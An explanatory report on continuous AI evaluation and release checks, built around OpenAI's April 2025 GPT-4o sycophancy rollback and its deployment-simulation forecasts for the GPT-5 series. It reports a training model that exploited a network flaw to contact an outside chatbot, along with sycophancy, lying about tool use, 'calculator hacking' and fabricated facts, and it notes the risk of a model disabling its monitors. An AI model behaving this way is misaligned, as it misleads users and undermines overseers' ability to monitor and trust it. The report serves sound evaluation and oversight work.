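# Continuous evaluation of AI models and the release check: timing, ownership and use of the results

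## What is tested, when, by whom and for whom

An evaluation of an AI model, or "eval", is a repeatable test in which the tester gives the model an input and scores the output by a stated rule. Companies run evaluations to see whether training is working, to find dangerous behaviour, to choose between two versions of a chatbot, or to produce results they can show a regulator. Some test a model continuously, from the first weeks of training until they retire it. Others rely mainly on a release check, a decision point at which bad results can stop the model from shipping. The timing matters. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, passed its release check, but the company withdrew it within days.

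### The stages of a model's life

A large language model is first trained to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Developers can already test copies saved during this training, and they mostly look for changes in the results. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) gives the example of a small model whose score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, falls by 20 points after its developers refresh the training data. The fall matters much more than the score itself because it points to a regression, which is a loss of quality or safety caused by a change.

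Fine-tuning comes next. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers, or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. They can now test whether the model follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests or cheats on its tasks, and they can also monitor it during training. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), describes how, on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model working on a training task that involved search used a flaw in the network's address system to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began to look three minutely later, and the work stopped two and a half hours after that. This was monitoring rather than evaluation, since nobody had chosen the input. Eight days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI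 training* proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would put a decision point inside training.

A developer's own staff often use a model before the public does, a stage known as internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the handling of a model into research, staff use and public release, with a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. OpenAI treats the move to staff use as a large change in risk because the model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. According to 日本時事新聞, the tests before this move include checks for specific failures, such as bypassing a security restriction, and replays of recorded sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to measure how the new model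 tends to behave.

A released model has many more users, and some will try to make it do harm. At release, OpenAI therefore runs a larger set of safety tests, attacks the model with automated tools, and publishes the results in a system card, which describes the model's tests and known limits. Outside testers examine the most capable models. Staff also review the alerts that monitoring raised during internal use.

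A model usually changes after release. The developer may retrain it, rewrite its standing instructions or alter the software that serves it, possibly without telling the businesses that rent it over the internet. In *AI Assurance*, a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) warn that one such update can silently change behaviour across every prompt in an application. A business's own edits carry the same risk. A new prompt that improves 90% of cases may break some of the remaining 10%, which the business can detect by rerunning the old cases and comparing the results.

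In production, where real users use the model, staff can observe things that no fixed test set contains. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that incoming data changes over time, and that people change their behaviour in response to the system and find uses for it that nobody planned. Repairs are also harder in production because the developer has to act quickly and has no time to retrain the whole model.

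### Kinds of test

| Kind | The question | A plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the model do at its best? | Set 200 programming problems and count the programs that work. |
| Safety | Could the model help someone cause serious harm? | Ask for a computer virus in fifty different wordings and count the useful answers. |
| Behaviour | What does the model tend to do when left to itself? | State a false fact with confidence and see whether the model agrees. |
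| Product quality | Does the finished product do its job? | Ask a shop's support assistant for a refund and check that the money went out. |
| Red teaming | How could a determined attacker break it? | Let specialists spend a week trying to get other customers' data out of a bank's chatbot. |
| A/B test | Which version works better for real users? | Give half the users the new version and half the old, and compare how many finish their task. |

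These kinds of testing overlap. Red teaming and A/B testing are methods that can serve different purposes, so a red team can test safety one week and product quality the next. A test's purpose can also change over time. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends starting a capability test at a low pass rate, with tasks the system still struggles with. Once the system passes nearly all of them, the test can measure little further progress, but it becomes a good regression test because a later fall in the score means that something broke.

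An A/B test measures what users do, but it needs enough traffic and takes days or weeks to produce a clear result. An offline evaluation uses a fixed set of inputs without live users and can run after every change, but it can create false confidence when the inputs do not resemble real use.

Every test also needs a grader. A computer program is cheap and consistent but may reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. A second AI model handles free text better, but someone has to check its grades against those of human experts, who are the best graders but also the slowest and most expensive.

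Models give different answers on different runs, so the pass rate needs a definition. If a system succeeds on a task with probability *p* and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, written pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that all *k* attempts succeed, written pass^k, is *p*^*k*. With *p* at 75% and three attempts, pass@k is about 98% and pass^k is about 42%. Pass@k matters to a programmer who can pick the best of three drafts, while pass^k matters to an airline whose assistant has to rebook every customer correctly.

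### Testing a model and testing a product

A product combines the model with prompts, tools such as a search engine or a booking system, and data such as a company's own documents. The software that lets a model use tools and take many steps is called a harness, and a test of an AI agent always tests the model and harness together. Faults in the test and the choice of harness can change the score considerably. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the benchmark CORE-Bench. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that certain tasks could not be reproduced exactly. With the faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. El Filali and Bedar describe another fault, in which a server cuts the end off a long prompt without warning and the model fails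 because it did not receive the question.

Many business products look up relevant documents and give them to the model along with the user's question, which adds another place for errors. The lookup can fetch the wrong document, or the model can fail to use the right one, and the final answer alone doesn't show which happened. Badagi and colleagues therefore want the lookup and the model's answer tested separately. They also warn against treating public benchmarks as proof that a product is ready, since a model that ranks first at coding may still repeatedly break a financial firm's formatting rules.

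A product test can also check the effects of a model's actions, as well as the text it writes. For example, if an assistant writes that it has booked a flight, the tester looks for the reservation in the database.

### Who writes the test, who runs it and who decides

An evaluation can have more than one owner, because it involves at least three jobs: writing the test, running it, and deciding what to do about the result. Anthropic tried several arrangements for its own tests and found that it worked best to have a central team own the shared software while subject experts and product teams write most of the tasks and run them. The company also encourages product managers and salespeople to add tasks, reasoning that the people closest to users know best what counts as success.

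For small changes, a rule can settle the decision. In a worked example from Anthropic's online academy, an invented claims system must keep personal details out of its logs. One of five checks fails because a free-text field contains a customer's name and phone number, so the software blocks the change. The team that owns the change still has to approve it.

Larger decisions usually go to people who neither wrote nor ran the tests. Under OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process.

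Outsiders can do some of the evaluation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and its models' alignment (whether they act as their developers intend). What testers can find depends on their access. Vadlamani and colleagues note that internal teams can inspect the training data and the model itself, while independent researchers and users mostly see only inputs and outputs. But these outsiders encounter failures in everyday use that may never appear in a controlled test.

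El Filali and Bedar add that engineers should not own evaluation alone, because a pass mark encodes how much risk the organisation accepts. Other staff need the results for their own work in any case, and they need different things from them:

- Product staff want to know whether a change helps users without breaking something that used to work.
- Designers want to see where people hesitate, misunderstand the system or give up.
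- Compliance staff want a dated record that ties a particular version to a particular requirement and names whoever accepted the result.
- Marketing staff want a comparison that they can publish and defend.

Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027) argue in *CIRCLE* that most tests serve these readers poorly, because benchmarks give people outside the technical team little evidence of how a system behaves where they work. They propose a six-stage method for evaluating AI in real settings, which starts from those people's concerns and turns each one into something countable. If a school fears that teachers will rely too heavily on a chatbot, evaluators can record how often teachers review the quizzes it writes. For designers, usability studies would show confusion and drop-off that a benchmark cannot detect. Evaluators then write up the findings separately for each audience, in plain language.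 The method takes time and money. Trials with human participants are far slower than automated tests, and Schwartz and colleagues concede that many teams could not sustain them alone.

One test run can sometimes measure several things. In *Evals for subjective, stateful agents*, Zhu and Arasanipalai (2026) describe how the video-editing company Descript replays real user projects whenever it considers a new model. It gets figures for quality, cost, speed and errors in under six hours.

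### One check before release, or testing all the time

Several papers from 2026 argue that a single check is not enough. Badagi and colleagues write that evaluation "cannot be a release gate run once before deployment", because the same test on the same system can give different scores on different days, and the provider may have changed the model in between. High scores over many weeks are therefore much stronger evidence than a single pass. Vadlamani and colleagues stress how little a test before deployment can anticipate. They add that companies can engineer a good result, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars that met emissions limits in the test but exceeded them on the road.

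The case for a final check rests on accountability. A release check fixes a version, a date, a threshold and a decision that somebody has to answer for. If the model later does harm, an investigator can ask who approved that version and on what evidence. A threshold set before the results arrive is also harder to relax when the launch date is close. If scores just keep changing every day, nobody may ever be obliged to refuse a release. El Filali and Bedar keep much of the release check, even though they open their paper by declaring that evaluation is "no longer a final checkpoint". In their scheme, the tester holds the model, the prompt and the tools fixed, runs the test repeatedly, and passes the result to someone who must deploy or block.

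A middle view is to use both approaches and schedule each test separately. Anthropic recommends running automated tests on every change to an agent and every model upgrade, monitoring from launch, running A/B tests for significant changes when there is enough traffic, and reading a sample of conversations each week. It recommends formal studies with trained human raters only for checking the automated graders and for matters of taste. OpenAI combined the two approaches for its Astra model in 2026 by requiring an alignment test before wider staff use and by monitoring everything the model did, including its written reasoning.

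These positions are closer than their slogans suggest. Badagi and colleagues want every change to trigger tests with pass marks, which amounts to many small release checks. The remaining disagreement is about how much a formal approval is worth when the product may change again the following week. Those who keep both kinds of testing also have to choose which evaluations are blocking, meaning that a failure stops the release, and which only track progress. The time an evaluation takes limits this choice, since a month-long human study cannot hold up a product that changes every day.

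## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a release check that passed a faulty model

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, it had already decided which evaluations could block a release, but none of them tested for sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or the user's own interests. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. That account, published on 2 May, a week after the launch, explains how the release check worked and why the update passed it.

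### The checks before launch

OpenAI's engineers test many small changes to a model's training separately, combine the ones that help, and evaluate the resulting model as a candidate for release. In April 2025, a candidate went through four kinds of checks.

| Check | What it covered | Role in the decision | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Evidence to weigh | Generally good |
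| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model feels to experienced model designers who talk to it at length | Evidence to weigh | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Blocking | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage | Evidence to weigh | Users seemed to like it |

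OpenAI also had some tests for hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but it used them mainly to track progress. It red-teamed frontier models and tested whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI expected this update to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it in advance.

The blocking tests mostly targeted users who want to misuse the model. Sycophancy harms users who have no bad intentions and may be enjoying the conversation. The safety evaluations could therefore work as designed and still let the update through.

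### How separate improvements added up to flattery

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer by combining several reward signals with different weights. These signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety, appeal to users, and adherence to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them.

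Training changes that each look harmless can together teach a model to flatter, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a user presents a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If one change to the training gives user approval a fifth of the total weight, the frank answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If a second change adds another fifth, the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.64.

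The update combined several changes, including changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the training data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. In a shorter account a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. Neither account includes an experiment that removes the changes one at a time, so how much each one contributed remains a guess.

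User approval also affected the choice of model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. They then tried those on some users in A/B tests. Users preferred the answers of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI had therefore trained the model partly on user approval, then used user approval both to choose it and as evidence that it was good, so the A/B test could hardly expose a bias that it shared with the training.

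### The launch and the rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints started right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that day, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the engineers did not want to destabilise the service or introduce new faults.

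The A/B test had also included real users but missed the problem, likely in part because OpenAI mostly looked at their ratings and habits in aggregate. After the launch, people could post whole conversations, compare them and write complaints. The launch also reached far more people, since ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

### Why the numbers won

Before the launch, the update had good results in offline evaluations and A/B tests, but some expert testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI considered withholding it on the testers' subjective impressions alone. It decided to launch because users had responded well, a decision it described a week later as "the wrong call".

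Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a clearer warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them that the team had said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI has an interest in describing the warning as vague, and employees may remember it as clearer than it was. In both accounts, people noticed something wrong before the launch.

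The timing of the tests explains little by itself. All four checks ran before release, and repeating them every week would have produced the same good results. Testing for sycophancy earlier might have helped, however. In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders were already receiving odd emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman later wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Regularly measuring sycophancy in production could have revealed the problem one version sooner. It would also have given the testers a better baseline, because comparing a new version with one that is already sycophantic understates the fault.

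Gaps in test coverage explain much more. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The difficulty of writing such a test hardly excuses the omission, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Anthropic has since measured sycophancy in live use too. Willison's *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”* quotes a May 2026 passage in which the company describes a classifier that assessed whether its model Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A test with too few questions on such topics could easily miss the problem.

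Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post that borrows OpenAI's title, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests override the vibe checks. This criticism is fair, but the mistake is connected to the gap in coverage, because without a sycophancy score the testers had only a feeling to set against good results. Commercial pressure made those results harder to resist, since the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure for the product team. Even a sycophancy score might not have blocked the release. If OpenAI had used it only to track progress, as it did with its deception tests, the company could have noted a bad result and launched anyway.

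Expert testers with a veto would also sometimes block a good update, and one failure isn't enough to estimate how often. A less drastic option than refusing the update was to hold HH for a few days and build a new test for the complaint before deciding whether to launch. For example, OpenAI could have given HH and the previous version a hundred bad plans and counted how often each one praised them. Work on sycophancy tests was already under way.

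It is also unclear who made the decision. OpenAI uses "we" throughout its account. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but they don't say who gave the final approval.

### What OpenAI promised and what later system cards show

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give spot checks more weight, improve its other tests and, in some cases, offer an early "alpha" version to volunteers. It would announce subtle updates and list their known limitations.

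OpenAI published sycophancy measurements within months of promising to make them. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes how the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better. Early A/B tests on real traffic are more persuasive, because a model trained on a sycophancy score should do well on a sycophancy test. In those tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. But the card's section on sycophancy gives no threshold at which a bad score would have stopped the launch.

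Later cards concentrate on problems related to sycophancy. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for emotional reliance, and *GPT-5.3 Instant* reports that scores on a test of this kind rose from 0.945 for GPT-5.1 Instant to 0.992 for GPT-5.3 Instant. Neither the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), whose safety chapter covers disallowed content, images and mental-health conversations, nor *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card for ChatGPT's next models, has a section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for it internally, but outsiders can no longer compare sycophancy scores from one model to the next. Emotional-reliance scores are a poor substitute, because a model can praise a bad business plan without making anyone depend on it.

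Sycophancy is still a problem across the industry. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports a Stanford study of how known weaknesses of language models change over time. Nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown.

The August 2026 card also records a new conflict between tests. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of the replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, the version for paying users, broke OpenAI's policy, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no such increase in its online experiments, so it released the model and said that it would keep monitoring and investigate the disagreement. As in April 2025, good results with real users outweighed a warning from another source. This time, however, the online experiments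 looked for harmful answers, so they were much better evidence of safety than a finding that users liked the model. The new model also did better in the simulated conversations than the May 2026 version had.

Evidence on the other promises is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before release, which resembles the alpha phase, although selected partners may use a model differently from ordinary ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an alignment test could block wider staff use of Astra, so at least some behaviour tests now have blocking power. The best evidence of change would be a launch that OpenAI abandoned because of a model's personality, but system cards are unlikely to reveal one because OpenAI publishes them for models it releases.

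Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for internal records on subjects including sycophancy, child safety and user retention.

### The dispute over shorter safety testing

Two weeks before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, the Financial Times reported that the company had sharply cut the time it gave people to test its models for safety. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays that testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with the new reasoning model o3. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who called this reckless because more powerful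 models call for more caution.

The sources had two more specific complaints. OpenAI had promised to have specialists fine-tune models on dangerous material and then test them, to find out what a determined attacker could get from them, but according to the report it had done this only with older and weaker models. The company also sometimes tested checkpoints, copies saved during development, and then released a later version. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

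OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Four days after the story, OpenAI published the new version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes this approach. Automated "scalable evaluations" run on every model the framework covers, with thresholds fixed in advance. Slower "deep dives", such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies, check whether the automated results can be trusted. When the news site Obsolete asked about the Financial Times story, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to this document.

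Automated tests can keep up with frequent releases, and they may check for known dangers more consistently than tired specialists. But someone has to think of a danger before anyone can automate a test for it. OpenAI had no test for the way the GPT-4o update failed, and the people who sensed the problem did so by talking to the model, which is much harder to fit into a few days.

The update doesn't prove the newspaper's sources right, however. They were mainly worried about severe risks from new frontier models, and five more months of testing for biological weapons risks would not have uncovered flattery. The framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It explicitly leaves persuasion to other processes and covers incremental updates only when a model's capabilities rise unexpectedly, so the flattery fell well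 outside its scope. The case is more relevant to the argument about checkpoints, because it showed that a few modest changes to training can noticeably alter a model's behaviour. A developer that tests one version and ships another therefore needs to show that the two behave alike, for instance by rerunning the tests or replaying past conversations through the new version.

### Rollback and irreversible release

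OpenAI could correct GPT-4o within days because it ran the model on its own servers. Every ChatGPT user got the new system prompt and then the older model without doing anything. Such quick correction makes it more reasonable to release a hosted model while some uncertainty remains, provided the developer watches it closely and is willing to withdraw it.

Even so, the rollback only partly fixed the problem. It restored GG, the version from late March, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was also sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people therefore continued to use a model with a milder form of the same fault, and it stayed the default until GPT-5 arrived in August. Even a quick rollback may also come too late for some users, because it can't undo what they have already done on a chatbot's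 advice. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was live for only a few days, so that update alone can't account for all of these cases.

The developer of an open-weight model doesn't have even this partial remedy. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download and run a copy. The company can publish a corrected version, but it can't delete the old copies or change the instructions that other people give them. It also can't monitor use or shut out people who abuse the model, which OpenAI lists among its possible safeguards for hosted models.

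The check before release therefore matters more. Under the Preparedness Framework, publishing a model's weights can require a new assessment even if the model hasn't changed. Testers should also consider what an attacker could achieve by fine-tuning the model, since anyone with the weights can try to train the refusals away. A developer can reduce the risk by hosting the model first and publishing the weights only after some weeks of ordinary use. That would give users time to find faults like GPT-4o's flattery while the company could still withdraw the model.

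## OpenAI's deployment simulation: testing a new model on past conversations

A developer can look for faults in a new model before release by testing it on conversations that people had with the old one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced this method, called deployment simulation, in June. It forecasts, for example, how many replies in every 100,000 will contain harassment, and the company can check the forecast once the model is in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a longer paper by OpenAI staff, measured how accurate these forecasts were for the GPT-5 series.

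### From old conversations to a forecast

The method works as follows:

1. OpenAI removes identifying details from recent conversations with the current model and picks user messages from them at random. Each message comes with the conversation that led up to it.
2. It deletes the current model's reply and everything after it.
3. The candidate for release writes a new reply.
4. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. Researchers add any important ones to their list.
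5. Researchers freeze the grader for each kind of misbehaviour, so that its instructions can no longer change, and count how often it flags a reply. That rate is the forecast.
6. After release, researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates with the forecast.

Suppose a user asked the old model to look up a train time. The candidate gets the same question. If it claims to have checked the timetable without doing so, the grader flags the reply as lying about tools. If the grader flags 200 of 100,000 replies for this, OpenAI forecasts the same rate in deployment.

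Freezing the graders matters because a stricter grader would find more misbehaviour even if the model had not changed. But frozen graders can still be wrong. If a grader misses half the cases both before and after release, the forecast can match the rate measured after release perfectly, even though both are half the true rate.

The new model also writes only one reply per conversation. The old model wrote all the earlier replies, so the simulation could miss faults that develop as a user and the new model respond to each other. OpenAI tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but its estimates did not meaningfully improve.

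### The trial on the GPT-5 series

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments of OpenAI's reasoning models between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, using GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. Eleven categories covered disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others covered forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task.

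The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, since those models were already in use. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team inspected the outcomes. The researchers therefore could not have fitted the April forecasts to the results, but these forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4.

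The team compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One was OpenAI's existing test of "challenging prompts", messages that had made earlier models misbehave. The other was to assume that every rate would be the same as for the previous model.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The simulation did best at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the test could not show a change.

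This result is less useful before a release than it looks, because nobody knows in advance which rates will change that much. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation predicted the right direction 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times. On the 14 smaller changes, that leaves 8 correct predictions for the simulation and 9 for the challenging prompts. A wrong direction matters less when the change is small, but a manager still can't assume that a new forecast has a 92% chance of being right. The summary at the top of The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% but omits that it applies only to the larger changes.

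The forecast rates also followed the real ones closely, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of forecast and outcome. On this scale, a forecast of 10 for a real rate of 20 is as large an error as a forecast of 100 for a real rate of 200. But much of the correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that copies the rates of GPT-5.2.

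A forecast that assumed no change was also hard to beat on average accuracy. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how unlikely it made the real outcome. If a forecast gives misbehaviour a probability *p*, and graders then find *K* cases in *N* replies, the score is −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*, and lower is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The test gave a p-value of 0.66, so if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur by chance about two thirds of the time.

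A few categories account for most of that outcome. These are rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

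The simulation almost exactly predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools, which is the kind of change a release check should catch. Its forecasts were much too low for fabricated facts and for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched the web. OpenAI expected calculator hacking to become much rarer, but it became three times as common. At the observed rate, 700,000 replies would contain about 246 cases, compared with 12 at the forecast rate.

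The simulation predicted rates more accurately than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. When a rate changes little, the old rate is already a good estimate, while the simulation still has errors. A developer could sensibly start from the old rate and treat a large simulated change as a reason to investigate.

The simulation gave more accurate rates than challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this as confirmation because they had corrected errors in their analysis after seeing the outcomes. The original forecasts from 6 March, the only ones that existed before release, did not significantly beat either method.

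### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users have changed what they ask or because the simulation differs from the live service. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by having GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again. The messages and the model were then the same as in production, so any remaining difference came mainly from the simulation.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live service. With a perfect copy of the live service, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold, compared with 21-fold for calculator hacking. The team suspected that the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live service, which it has since fixed. OpenAI put the median error at only 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 would be about 15 or 6.7.

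The team sampled conversations from long periods to cover more kinds of use, but later found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Using only the latest conversations may therefore give better forecasts. Some of the weekly variation may have come from changes OpenAI made to the live service, such as new system prompts.

### The conversations OpenAI left out

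The ChatGPT forecasts cover only part of OpenAI's business. The sample excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, and the API through which other companies build products. It also excluded employees' chats, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and conversations of users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The forecast rates may therefore not apply to the customers of a bank that runs its own assistant through the API. But the bank could use the same method on its own records if it has enough conversations and permission to use them.

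The 20 categories also have gaps. They include reinforcing a user's delusions and encouraging emotional dependence, but not sycophancy in general, which was the fault in the GPT-4o update. The search for new misbehaviour is meant to cover such gaps. In a retrospective trial, it found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, so OpenAI would have known about the problem before release if it had run the search then. But one success with a fairly common behaviour gives little idea of how often the search would miss something subtler.

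Outside researchers normally cannot use private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested a substitute called WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. Williams and colleagues report that forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough for a rough independent check on ordinary chat. They are far less accurate for misbehaviour linked to tools and long tasks, because WildChat consists mostly of short conversations without tools. Sheahan and Carroll found errors for this kind of misbehaviour about 37 times as large as in the other categories.

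### Why a clean sample can still hide a rare failure

Suppose a tester replays 100,000 messages and finds no case of some dangerous behaviour. The true rate could still be above zero. If each reply fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* replies is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

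With 100,000 clean replies, the bound is about 3 per 100,000. A service that sends 100 million replies a day could have up to 3,000 failures a day without contradicting the test. Lowering the bound to one in 10 million would take about 30 million clean replies.

The real uncertainty is usually larger because replies to similar messages are not fully independent, next month's users may ask for different things, and graders miss cases. If a grader catches only half of the cases, the bound doubles to about 6 per 100,000.

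New kinds of misbehaviour are even harder to detect, because an auditor can easily overlook a single strange reply. When Williams and colleagues searched 700,000 real GPT-5.4 replies for new problems, they assumed the search would catch any that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, they could rule out only new behaviours that occur in more than about 3 per 100,000 replies. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

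This limit is acceptable for many faults. A chatbot does little harm if it wrongly claims to have checked a timetable in one of every 200,000 messages. The limit matters when a single failure could be catastrophic, such as a model giving useful help towards a biological weapon, carrying out an autonomous cyberattack, or deliberately disabling the systems that monitor it. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

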